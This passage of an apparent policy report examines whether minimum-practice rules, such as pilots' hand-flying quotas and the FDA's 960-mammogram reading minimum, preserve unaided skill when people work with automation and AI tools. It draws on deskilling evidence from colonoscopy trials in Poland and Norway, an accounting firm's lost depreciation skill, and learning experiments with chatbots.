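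The results for mental tasks are more relevant to inspectors, whose work is largely reading, comparing and diagnosing. But they don't show how much practice an airline or agency should require. None of the pilots practised navigating by beacon, so the researchers could not compare people who practised a little with people who practised a lot. They also had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so some of the weaknesses may predate automation. They recommend practising mental skills more often but don't say how often.

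Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots, roughly every two minutes, what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that pilots who closely follow what the automation is doing may keep more of their skill, though the correlation could also just mean that inattentive people make more mistakes. If the researchers are right, how pilots behave while the automation is on also matters, and a quota for hand flying would not address that.

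*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) provides stronger support for requiring practice. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots each flew an instrument landing approach by hand, without the flight director. They were in four groups, captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. *Stirring the Pot*, a study with the same four groups, also linked manual skill to recent practice, especially among long-haul pilots.

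This result is consistent with Casner and colleagues' finding that 747 pilots had kept their hand control. They counted only large errors, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann scored how far each pilot strayed from the ideal path. A pilot can become less precise long before she misses an assigned speed by 10 knots.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots doesn't establish a minimum amount of practice. The two groups also fly different aircraft and keep different hours, so practice may not explain the whole difference between them. Even if it does, the comparison shows only that more practice is better than less. The researchers suggest extra training for long-haul crews, or having pilots alternate between long and short routes.

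The right amount of practice also depends on how fast a rusty pilot recovers. RASG-PA cites a 2011 master's thesis by Puentes, who reported that skill returned to as much as 75% of proficiency after as little as five minutes' practice. That would favour a short refresher when the skill is needed rather than constant practice. A pilot whose autopilot fails near the ground may not have five minutes, though an agency that loses an AI tool would usually have longer.

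### What happens without a quota

The DOT inspector general's auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines for their 2016 report. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions, and one of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, where managers said its pilots rarely if ever flew. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide analysis to check this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand.

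In an earlier safety alert, in January 2013, the FAA had urged airlines to promote hand flying. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the agency had not determined whether pilots flew by hand more often afterwards. The auditors asked the FAA to develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training to maintain their manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to the manoeuvres it had added to its training rules. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew these would be enough. The FAA now asks any airline that wants a quota how it knows the quota would be enough.

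Hand flying seems to have remained rare. Flight data reported by RASG-PA show that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* cites a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, in which only 36% of pilots said their airline supported hand flying without restrictions. Some restrictions are sensible. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 70% of respondents said their airline supported hand flying with limits, including for bad weather, traffic and fatigue.

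Pilots also hold back from flying by hand because airlines monitor their flight data. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a training trade press article, describes a small survey of training managers and chief pilots, the people who would have to run a quota, at just over 20 airlines. Sunjoo Advani, whose company ran the survey, presented the results in a talk he developed with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Respondents said that pilots feared showing up in the data if they strayed from the normal flight path, and that less experienced pilots practised least. About 30% admitted that they knew little about how well their own pilots could fly by hand. Respondents disagreed about whether some hand flying should be mandatory, and Advani said that compulsion does not always work better.

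Asking pilots how much they practise is not a reliable check. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. About 75% of them said they practised these skills often, according to *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017), but their average grades fell well below the FAA's standard for airline pilots, ranging from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns, where 4 met the standard. Either the pilots practised less than they thought, or they practised something easier than what Gillen tested.

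### Whether the objections hold

If an airline adopted the FAA's example of ten hours a month, a pilot who flew manually for five minutes a flight would need 120 flights to meet the quota. The pilots in Casner's study flew an average of 623 hours a year, or about 52 a month, so ten hours would be almost a fifth of their flying time and an even larger share of their time at the controls. Much of the manual flying would have to be done in cruise, but airlines require the autopilot at high altitude, where aircraft fly closer together. A first officer who had logged only six hours by the 28th of the month would have a strong incentive to switch off the autopilot on a stormy approach to a busy airport.

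The FAA is right to warn against a rule like that, but ten hours is a very demanding quota, and a smaller one would be less dangerous. An airline could ask for one hand-flown arrival a month, on a day the captain considers suitable, with a simulator session for anyone who never had suitable weather. The danger hardly arises for an inspector who reads a batch of records at her desk.

The objection that nobody has validated a number is harder to answer. None of these studies compared several amounts of practice and found a level below which pilots became unsafe, so an airline that required one manual arrival a month would be guessing. Managers might take meeting the quota as proof of skill even if it was too low, while a quota that was too high would add risk to flights for little benefit.

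The FAA's alternative also involves guessing, because it asks pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand "at least periodically", and somebody has to decide whether that means every week or every year. The FAA does set fixed counts for other kinds of flying. Casner and colleagues see the influence of the 1971 study in the six-month limit for instrument flying. That study tested a single gap of four months, so by itself it could support a requirement for regular practice but could not show that the required six approaches were the right number.

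An airline could gather the missing evidence by asking some crews to hand-fly one arrival a month and others four, then testing both groups in a simulator a year later, with failed instruments and no flight management computer. Comparing pilots who already choose to hand-fly often with those who don't would cost less but be less convincing, because the first group may have been better to begin with. Trying a quota is therefore the most direct way to validate one, and if airlines read the FAA's advice as a reason not to try, the evidence the agency asks for may never appear.

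A pilot can also meet a quota without practicing the skills she needs to maintain. Under the FAA's definition, she can be flying manually with the flight director and autothrottle on. She could log ten hours by following the flight director's commands, but Casner and colleagues think that probably isn't enough to keep her instrument scanning sharp. She also wouldn't have to work out her own position or diagnose a fault, the tasks on which their pilots did worst. A useful quota would have to specify the skill, for example by requiring an arrival without the flight director or the moving map.

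Leaving the choice to captains also has a weakness, because the pilots who most need practice may get the least. The FAA tells crews to consider crew experience, among other factors, so a captain may reasonably keep the autopilot on when a new first officer is flying. If every captain she flies with does the same, she will stay inexperienced at manual flying.

A defender of the FAA could reply that leaving hand flying to pilots' discretion has never been fairly tested, because many airlines restrict it and many pilots fear that flight data will be used against them. RASG-PA proposes that airlines address both problems by publishing clear policies, reassuring pilots that they will not be punished for hand flying, and tolerating more variation in the data while pilots are practising. If pilots then flew by hand much more often, a quota might be unnecessary. To find out, an airline would have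 to measure each pilot's hand flying, and it would then have to decide what to do about the pilots who had done none.

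## Minimum reading volumes for mammography

The FAA wants scientific evidence before an airline sets a quota for manual flying. Since the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required physicians who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) to interpret a minimum number. Researchers have compared physicians who read hundreds of mammograms a year with those who read thousands. In the largest studies, the busier readers raise false alarms less often but find cancers at about the same rate.

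Reading mammograms is like screening a plant's problem reports or a bank's loan files, because nearly all the cases are normal and the reader is looking for the few that aren't. The reading quota is also a good test of what happens when readers start using AI tools under an existing minimum, since a physician can apparently meet the whole quota with a tool switched on.

### 960 examinations in two years

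The FDA sets mammography rules under the Mammography Quality Standards Act (MQSA) of 1992. The eCFR's *Quality standards* (21 CFR 900.12) normally requires new physicians to read 240 mammographic examinations under direct supervision within six months before they can read alone. Once they have been qualified for about two years, they must have read at least 960 in the previous 24 months. They also need 15 continuing education credits every three years, which can't replace the reading requirement.

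The clinic keeps the records, and inspectors review them once a year. According to the 1997 rule, available on govinfo, these inspectors work for FDA or for a state, and federal inspectors check the states' work by inspecting a sample of the same clinics. If the inspectors come on 20 May, the clinic can choose to end the 24-month period on that day, on 31 March or on any day in between. A physician who had read 940 examinations in the 24 months to 31 March and 965 in the 24 months to 20 May would pass if the clinic chose 20 May.

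A physician who falls short must stop reading alone until she has made up the difference under direct supervision, up to 240 examinations. She must do the supervised reading in the six months before she resumes. Suppose Joan Pritchard, an invented radiologist, has read 800. She needs 160 more. If she had read only 500, she would need 240 and could then work alone again with a total of 740. The eCFR requires the supervisor to review, discuss and confirm each diagnosis and sign the report, but Pritchard would not have to reach any particular score.

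The 24-month period allows long gaps. Pritchard could read all 960 mammograms in the first six months and none for the next year and a half, whereas a pilot's landings count for only 90 days. FDA chose the long period to accommodate sabbaticals and physicians who fill in for others.

Physicians may also count mammograms that another physician has read, but they may not count the same mammogram twice. Under the experience requirement, the second physician may know the first one's opinion before reading the mammogram. FDA therefore accepted readings made with another person's help long before questions arose about help from AI.

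### Where the number came from

FDA's *Quality Standards and Certification Requirements for Mammography Facilities; Personnel Requirements* (1996), a proposed rule, expressed the minimum as an average of 40 examinations a month. FDA explained why it averaged over two years but cited no study to support the figure of 40. One commenter asked for something better than "an artificial number". FDA replied that numbers alone cannot guarantee competency but some minimum experience is necessary.

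Other commenters wanted FDA to measure proficiency directly. One proposed examining physicians when they first qualify and periodically afterwards, and another proposed letting physicians read a set of test mammograms instead of meeting the monthly average. FDA's advisory committee discussed proficiency testing but did not recommend it. FDA said there were too few data on how well physicians read mammograms to tell whether they generally needed testing.

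When FDA (2023) updated the rules, commenters asked it to raise the minimum of 960. FDA accepted that a higher minimum might have benefits but feared that some physicians would be unable to meet it and that women would lose access to mammography. It also declined to require test sets as part of continuing education. The minimum is therefore a compromise between skill and access, and FDA does not claim that it marks the point below which readers become unsafe.

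Other countries set much higher minimums than the US equivalent of 480 a year. Australia requires 2,000, and the breast screening programme of England's National Health Service (NHS) required 5,000 in 2021. Up to 1,000 of the English total can be mammograms of women with symptoms. The English number also came from expert opinion, according to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), a study of the programme. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* notes that European guidelines suggest from 3,500 to 11,000 a year. This disagreement suggests that there is no obvious threshold below which readers become dangerous.

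### Fewer false alarms, but not more cancers

The English study, the largest of the main studies, covered 759 readers and the mammograms of 6.1 million women over three years. Two people read each mammogram, but the researchers used only the first reader's decisions because in many centres the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. They estimated how results changed with the number of cases a person read.

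| Cases read per year | Women the reader would recall for more tests | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

For every 10,000 women screened, a reader with 10,000 cases a year would recall about 130 fewer women than a reader with 2,000, and would find practically the same number of cancers. Fewer recalls are a benefit because a recall means further tests and anxiety for women who mostly turn out to be healthy, but the extra practice would not make readers noticeably better at detecting cancer.

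US results are similar. Group Health Research Institute's *Time to raise how many mammograms radiologists must read?* (2011) describes a study, led by the institute's Diana Buist, of 120 radiologists and 783,965 screening mammograms. Radiologists who read more mammograms had fewer false positives without missing more cancers. Radiologists found cancer at the highest rate when at least a fifth of the mammograms they read were diagnostic, meaning done to investigate a symptom or an earlier abnormality. FDA has since declined to require a minimum number of diagnostic mammograms, again because of concerns about access.

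In Norway, Solveig Hoff and colleagues analysed nearly 2.4 million readings by 121 radiologists over ten years. According to Rosenberg's editorial on their results, false positives were high among radiologists who read fewer than 2,000 a year, while cancer detection depended less on volume but was best between 4,000 and 10,000. Sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader catches, tended to fall above 10,000, possibly because of fatigue and time pressure. A minimum that pushed staff to read for very long hours could therefore do some harm.

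Results vary more among smaller studies. In two regional British studies of 37 readers each, busier readers in the East Midlands recalled fewer women, but researchers in Scotland found no difference on any measure. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The seven who did not routinely read mammograms caught 84% of the cancers, against 85% for the others, but correctly cleared only 56% of the healthy women, against 66%. Readers may behave differently in such tests than in a clinic, because they know that no patient depends on their answers and the test sets contain far more cancers than a normal day's work.

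Reading volume may affect how many cancers are missed even when detection rates are steady. The English researchers could not trace cancers that both readers missed and that were diagnosed between screenings. But busier readers missed fewer of the cancers that the other reader caught, 0.46 per 1,000 women at 15,000 cases a year compared with 0.97 at 2,000. The researchers treat this result cautiously because it depends on whom a reader is paired with and who settles disagreements.

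### Why busier readers might be better anyway

None of these studies randomly assigned readers to read more or fewer mammograms, so practice may not be the cause of the difference. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* suggests that clinics may give more work to readers who are already good at it. If so, doubling a poor reader's caseload would not make her a better reader.

The difference may also come from how people read rather than how much. Someone who reads 10,000 mammograms a year is likely to read them in long sessions, while someone who reads 480 may fit in a few between other tasks. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* reports that reading in uninterrupted batches has reduced recalls without affecting the number of cancers found. A clinic could get that benefit by scheduling reading in batches, without changing anyone's total.

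Career experience also complicates the comparison. In the Norwegian data, false positives stayed high for a radiologist's first 20,000 mammograms. A reader on the English minimum would reach that number in four years, but one on the US minimum would need more than 40. The English researchers did not know how long each reader had been working, so some of the apparent effect of the current year's practice may come from practice years ago. This matters because a currency rule can only ensure that people have practised recently.

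Practice probably accounts for some of the difference, since the pattern appears in several countries and the explanation is plausible. The case for raising the US minimum also depends on the drawbacks. Buist's team estimated that a minimum of 1,000 screening mammograms a year would spare more than 71,000 American women a year a false-positive work-up, and that a minimum of 1,500 would spare more than 117,000. But 38% of the radiologists in their study read fewer than 1,500, and some of them might stop reading mammograms if the minimum were raised to that level. The estimate also assumes that women moved to a busier radiologist would do as well as that radiologist's existing patients.

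### What the count leaves to the audit

Besides the minimum reading volume, FDA also requires every clinic to follow up its positive mammograms and compare its physicians' reports with the pathology results. At least once a year, the clinic must calculate three figures for each physician and for the clinic as a whole: the share of positive mammograms that led to a cancer diagnosis within a year, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, and the share of women recalled. A designated physician reviews the figures and tells colleagues their results.

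However, the clinic does not have to act on these figures. The rules contain no performance benchmarks, and FDA expects its inspectors to check that the clinic has calculated the figures but generally not to record them. A physician who reads 960 mammograms could therefore remain qualified despite missing an unusual number of cancers.

An audit of a physician who reads only the US minimum of 960 mammograms would reveal little about her detection rate. At the English rate, those mammograms would include about seven detectable cancers, so missing two more or two fewer could easily be due to chance. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a physician needs to read 2,770 screening mammograms a year for 95% confidence that she performs adequately. The US average is 1,777. In the practice studied, one year of data was enough to judge each physician's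 recall rate but not her cancer detection rate. A minimum high enough for audits to measure detection reliably would have to be several times higher than one set to preserve access to screening.

### Whether readings made with AI count

The FDA requires physicians to have "interpreted or multi-read" 960 examinations and sets no condition about software. The American College of Radiology states the requirement in much the same terms. An AI-assisted reading therefore seems to count like any other, as long as the physician interprets the mammogram. This is an inference from the rule's wording rather than an FDA decision about AI, so the question remains open.

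Current tools fit that wording. MammoScreen 4, for example, marks suspicious areas on the mammogram and scores them while the physician is reading. The clearance document, as reproduced by Innolitics, describes it as an aid and warns against managing patients on the tool's analysis alone. The physician still interprets the image, but she may look first, longest or only at the areas the tool has marked. The clinic records that examination the same way as one in which she searched the whole image by herself.

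If FDA counts aided and unaided readings alike, the minimum requires practice at reading mammograms but not at reading them unaided. Pritchard could read 960 with MammoScreen and none without it, and still be fully qualified if the tool failed. The clinic's audit would not reveal a problem either, because it would measure Pritchard and the tool together. Studies of endoscopists offer some evidence on whether her unaided reading would get worse.

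In 2023, FDA confirmed that clinics must be able to display stored digital mammograms without the marks that computer-aided detection software adds, because the marks can obscure parts of the image. Clinics therefore already hold large collections of unmarked mammograms, and for many of these, they know whether the patient turned out to have cancer. Clinics could use them to test physicians' unaided reading at little cost, but FDA does not require it.

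### How inspection differs

Mammography is very well suited to a minimum count because each case is short and resembles the next, so it makes sense to add up 960 of them. By contrast, a bank examiner may lead four examinations in a year, and two weeks at a small rural lender give different practice from two weeks at a bank with complicated securities.

Physicians also learn the outcomes of many of their cases. A biopsy can confirm or rule out cancer, usually within months, and when a clinic hears of a cancer in a former patient, it must review her earlier mammograms. An inspector who overlooks a failing valve may never hear about it. The plant may replace the valve for other reasons, or the valve may fail years later, after several other inspectors have walked past it. When an inspector reports a problem, her own agency decides how serious it is, so her judgment can't be checked against an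 independent result.

Some parts of an inspection are closer to mammography. The problem reports Ruth Hallam reviews are short, numerous and mostly unremarkable, much like mammograms, so counting them would make sense. But no later test would routinely show which ones she had misjudged.

FDA faces the same difficulty with the government inspectors who check mammography clinics. Imaging Technology News' *What It Takes to Remain an MQSA-Qualified Inspector* (2018) reported that inspectors had to meet continuing experience and education requirements, and that an experienced FDA inspector audited each of them every year during a real inspection. FDA observes inspectors at work because there are no pathology results to show what they have missed.

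## What happened to unaided skill after automation in endoscopy and accounting

A radiologist can apparently meet the US mammography minimum while reading every image with an AI tool. The most direct research on whether such use weakens unaided skill is in colonoscopy. In Poland, experienced doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without AI after they began using it on other patients. In Norway, doctors who stopped using an AI tool did about as well as they had before adopting it. The clearest evidence of skill loss comes from an accounting firm whose staff had let software do a task for seven years. There appear to be no such studies of government inspectors or bank examiners, and none of the research tested whether regular unaided practice prevents the loss.

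### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools mark suspected growths on the live video.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The tool then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those from roughly the three months after. They excluded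 each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the tool's arrival to give the doctors time to get used to it.

| | Unaided, before AI arrived | Unaided, after AI arrived | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Colonoscopies with at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The rate fell at all four centres and for most of the 19 endoscopists, though four improved. All 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

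The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often after AI was introduced as before. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. The growths they missed may therefore have been mostly less dangerous ones, but there were too few advanced adenomas and cancers to be sure.

Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like, especially as they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the tool and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected a computer to help. If the problem is attention rather than memory, endoscopists might recover quickly once they know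 that no other person or tool is checking the images.

### What else could explain the fall

After the AI tool arrived, the date determined whether it was on or off, but the comparison between the months before and after its arrival was not randomised, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it, over about the same length of time. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, or the patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could not check whether the doctors were rushing, because they had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.

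In a randomised trial elsewhere, the same tool had increased detection by about a fifth. In Poland, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. After adjustment this drop was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. If it was real and the tool was helping, something else must have lowered detection on the days with AI too. That could have been the mix of patients or the heavier workload, or the doctors may have been searching less carefully even with the tool on.

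Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest detection rate before AI (39.7%) had the largest fall (12.1 points).

Outside experts raised similar doubts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it, and suggested seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

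The researchers have become more cautious. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk first said that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025, replying to letters about the study, they and a colleague described it as hypothesis-generating and said the field needed better trials to determine whether the effect was genuine. The study gives good reason to worry about deskilling, but it does not reliably estimate how much occurs.

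### A trial that took the tool away

The most informative later result comes from a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is quicker to confirm than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory result. Doctors counted as experienced if they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial.

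| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI tool. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, roughly as expected if the tool had no lasting effect.

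This is compatible with the Polish result because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once people no longer have the tool. A temporary effect would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of knowledge.

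The trial could also have missed a real loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a small improvement, or anything in between. These doctors also gained nothing from the tool while they had it, and the researchers suggest that some may have disliked it and used it poorly. Doctors who paid little attention to the tool would have been unlikely to become dependent on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

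A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that endoscopists maintained their unaided detection rates after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are less reassured, because doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by the tool. Their own trial has the same weakness, since it ran from 2021 to 2025.

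The two study designs apply to different problems for an inspection agency. If a supplier withdraws a tool for months, inspectors resemble the Norwegian doctors, and a short dip in performance may be all the agency has to plan for. An inspector who must check a tool's output while still using it is closer to the Polish doctors. Even if her unaided reading would recover after the agency took the tool away, that would not help her check its output while she is using it.

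### An accounting firm that lost a skill

Accountants have to record how a company's buildings, machines and vehicles lose value, and in some countries the tax rules for this differ from the accounting rules. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it write off €25,000 in the first year. The accountant has to record the €15,000 difference, carry it forward and adjust it each year. If she forgets, the error can build up over several years and become very difficult to trace across hundreds of assets.

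*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a northern European firm of nearly 1,000 people that did this work for clients. In 2008 the firm bought specialised software that calculated the depreciation, tracked the differences and produced finished tax reports. The software also suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. The accountants entered the data, submitted the reports and remained responsible for them.

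In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that lacked these functions, because they wanted the whole company on one platform. They did not realise how much the accountants depended on the old software. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the accountants had not known the old software was doing it for them. The firm had to bring in consultants from that software's maker to trace the missing figures and correct the tax reports.

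### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a set of feedback loops. An accountant can make a burdensome task easier gradually, by paying attention to it and practising, or at once, by handing it to software. Relying on software that works well tends to make her complacent. She then stops following what the software is doing, keeping up with the tax rules and checking the reports, so her skill declines. Doing the task herself would now be harder than before, which gives her another reason to rely on the software.

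Managers also reinforced the loss of skill. The software saved time and caused no visible problems, so managers saw little reason to insist that staff maintain their knowledge. This gave the accountants even less reason to pay attention.

The software's reliability hid all this. Accountants had routinely dealt with the tax office, but the software eliminated most of the errors and unclear items that had prompted the office's questions. The reports were right whether or not the accountants understood them, so a supervisor who looked only at the finished work would have seen an improvement. An inspection agency that judged its staff by their AI-assisted reports could likewise miss a decline in their skill.

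The firm took some precautions. It appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, and the software could show how it had reached its figures. But the accountants rarely looked at these explanations, and nobody tested what they knew. One recalled often not paying attention during internal training because the software already handled everything. The appointed expert left soon after the firm dropped the software, taking much of the remaining knowledge.

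This is a warning for agencies that rely on refresher courses. Reactor inspectors may sit through their 36 or 72 hours of training in much the same way once a tool does the reading for them. It also shows that leaving unaided work to a small audit team is risky, because an agency could lose the skill when one or two people resign.

### What recovery took

The accountants used old client records and spreadsheets to work out how the software had made its calculations. They studied its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. Managers arranged workshops on example cases and sent staff on outside courses, this time making attendance compulsory. They also had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm decided to drop the software, the staff's skills were clearly improving.

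An agency that lost a tool for three weeks would not have time for its staff to relearn the work this way. But the accountants had done hardly any unaided work for seven years, and they had to relearn the task while clients and the tax office waited for corrections. People who had kept some practice might well recover faster, though the case includes no such group for comparison.

The evidence is mainly 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues arrived after it had happened, so they reconstructed it partly from what people remembered. Their account of what went wrong is convincing, since the missing entries and the consultants' repairs were real. But they did not test anyone's skill, so they cannot show how much each accountant forgot.

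Some of the accountants may have had less skill to lose. Two joined the department at around the time the software arrived. They knew the standard cases but never developed the deeper knowledge of a colleague who had worked there for years before the software. The firm as a whole lost the ability to do the task partly because newer staff had never fully learned it.

### Auditors who had always had help

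Auditing is closer than endoscopy to a bank examiner's work. Before examining a company's accounts, auditors identify its main business risks, and large audit firms have long given them software to guide this work. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, asked auditors from three large international firms to list, without their usual software, the main business risks in an industry they knew. Auditors whose firm's software normally gave less support listed more of the relevant risks.

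The researchers did not assign auditors to firms, and the firms may have differed in hiring or training. The auditors also took no earlier test, so the result does not show whether they had forgotten the risks or never learned them. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) read the result as evidence that restrictive systems hampered learning early in auditors' careers. An agency can restore a lost skill with practice, but practice alone may not help someone who was never taught what to look for.

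Researchers in this field have also considered changing the tool instead of limiting its use. Arnold, Collier and colleagues, in *Can knowledge based systems be designed to counteract deskilling effects?*, worked on redesigning decision aids so that novices develop expertise while using them. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, worry about professions as well as individuals, because a profession may stop advancing if its members rely too heavily on such aids. A better tool could reduce the need for an unaided minimum, but the accounting software already provided explanations of its calculations, and users mostly ignored them.

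### How skills fade without practice

Much more research covers what happens when people stop doing a task altogether. In the meta-analysis *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled the results of dozens of studies and found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Someone who was average when training ended would then perform about as well as the bottom tenth of newly trained people.

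People retained physical skills better than cognitive ones, and lost more skill at tasks that depend on accuracy than at tasks that depend on speed. Similarly, in studies of pilots, those who rarely flew by hand could still control the aircraft but lost track of where they were. Searching a year of maintenance records for a recurring fault is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so an inspector's ability to do it will probably fade sooner than her ability to read a gauge.

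In studies of this kind, participants usually learn a new task and are retested after a gap. An inspector with ten years' experience would probably forget more slowly. The research is also more relevant to Ruth Hallam's two years at a desk than to her months with an AI tool, when she was still inspecting. It is hard to say how much of her skill at reading full reports she kept through that work.

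### People who learn with the tool switched on

Experiments on learning with AI address a different worry, that trainees never acquire a skill. Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students who practised without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that neither group could use AI for. Students whose chatbot gave hints rather than answers did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

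In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the developers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

Both experiments were short, and neither tested people after years of work. They also can't show skill loss, because the participants were still learning the skill. But they are better evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, because AI use was assigned at random. They suggest that an agency should worry about trainees at least as much as about experienced staff.

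Trainees in endoscopy have not shown the same harm. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. The study included only six endoscopists, however, so the result could easily reflect differences between the individual doctors. The less experienced doctors in Norway did no worse after losing the tool, but there was no similar group that had never used it, so they might have improved more had they never used it.

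The kind of help each tool gives may explain some of the difference. A colonoscopy tool marks something on the screen, and the doctor still has to look at it and decide what it is. A chatbot that summarises problem reports does the searching and much of the judging, so a trainee who reads only the summary may never see what a serious report looks like among the trivial ones.

### Whether unaided practice was tested as a remedy

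Several doctors responded to the Polish study by proposing a requirement much like an unaided minimum. In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate measurements of performance with and without AI. They do not think hospitals should retreat from AI. In their view, a doctor who leaves some of the searching to a tool may use that attention better elsewhere. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills she needs when the tool is absent or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov proposed sessions without AI for trainees and structured tests of competence.

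These proposals are sensible, but nobody has compared doctors who had such sessions with doctors who did not. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues likewise left the question of how to prevent skill erosion to future research. The accountants at the firm they studied recovered through a mix of unaided work, courses and workshops, so it is impossible to say how much the unaided work contributed.

The Polish study comes closest to a test of whether regular unaided work preserves skill, although it was not designed as one. After AI was introduced, doctors did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, it did so even though the doctors were working unaided almost half the time. An agency that required inspectors to do 10% or 20% of their inspections without AI could not assume that this would be enough.

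Unaided practice may still be useful. None of the Polish doctors used AI all the time, and their skills might have declined further if they had. Their unaided days were ordinary working days, not exercises designed to maintain a skill. If their attention slipped because they had got used to being prompted, a few sessions after which someone showed them what they had missed might help more than additional unaided days of the same kind.

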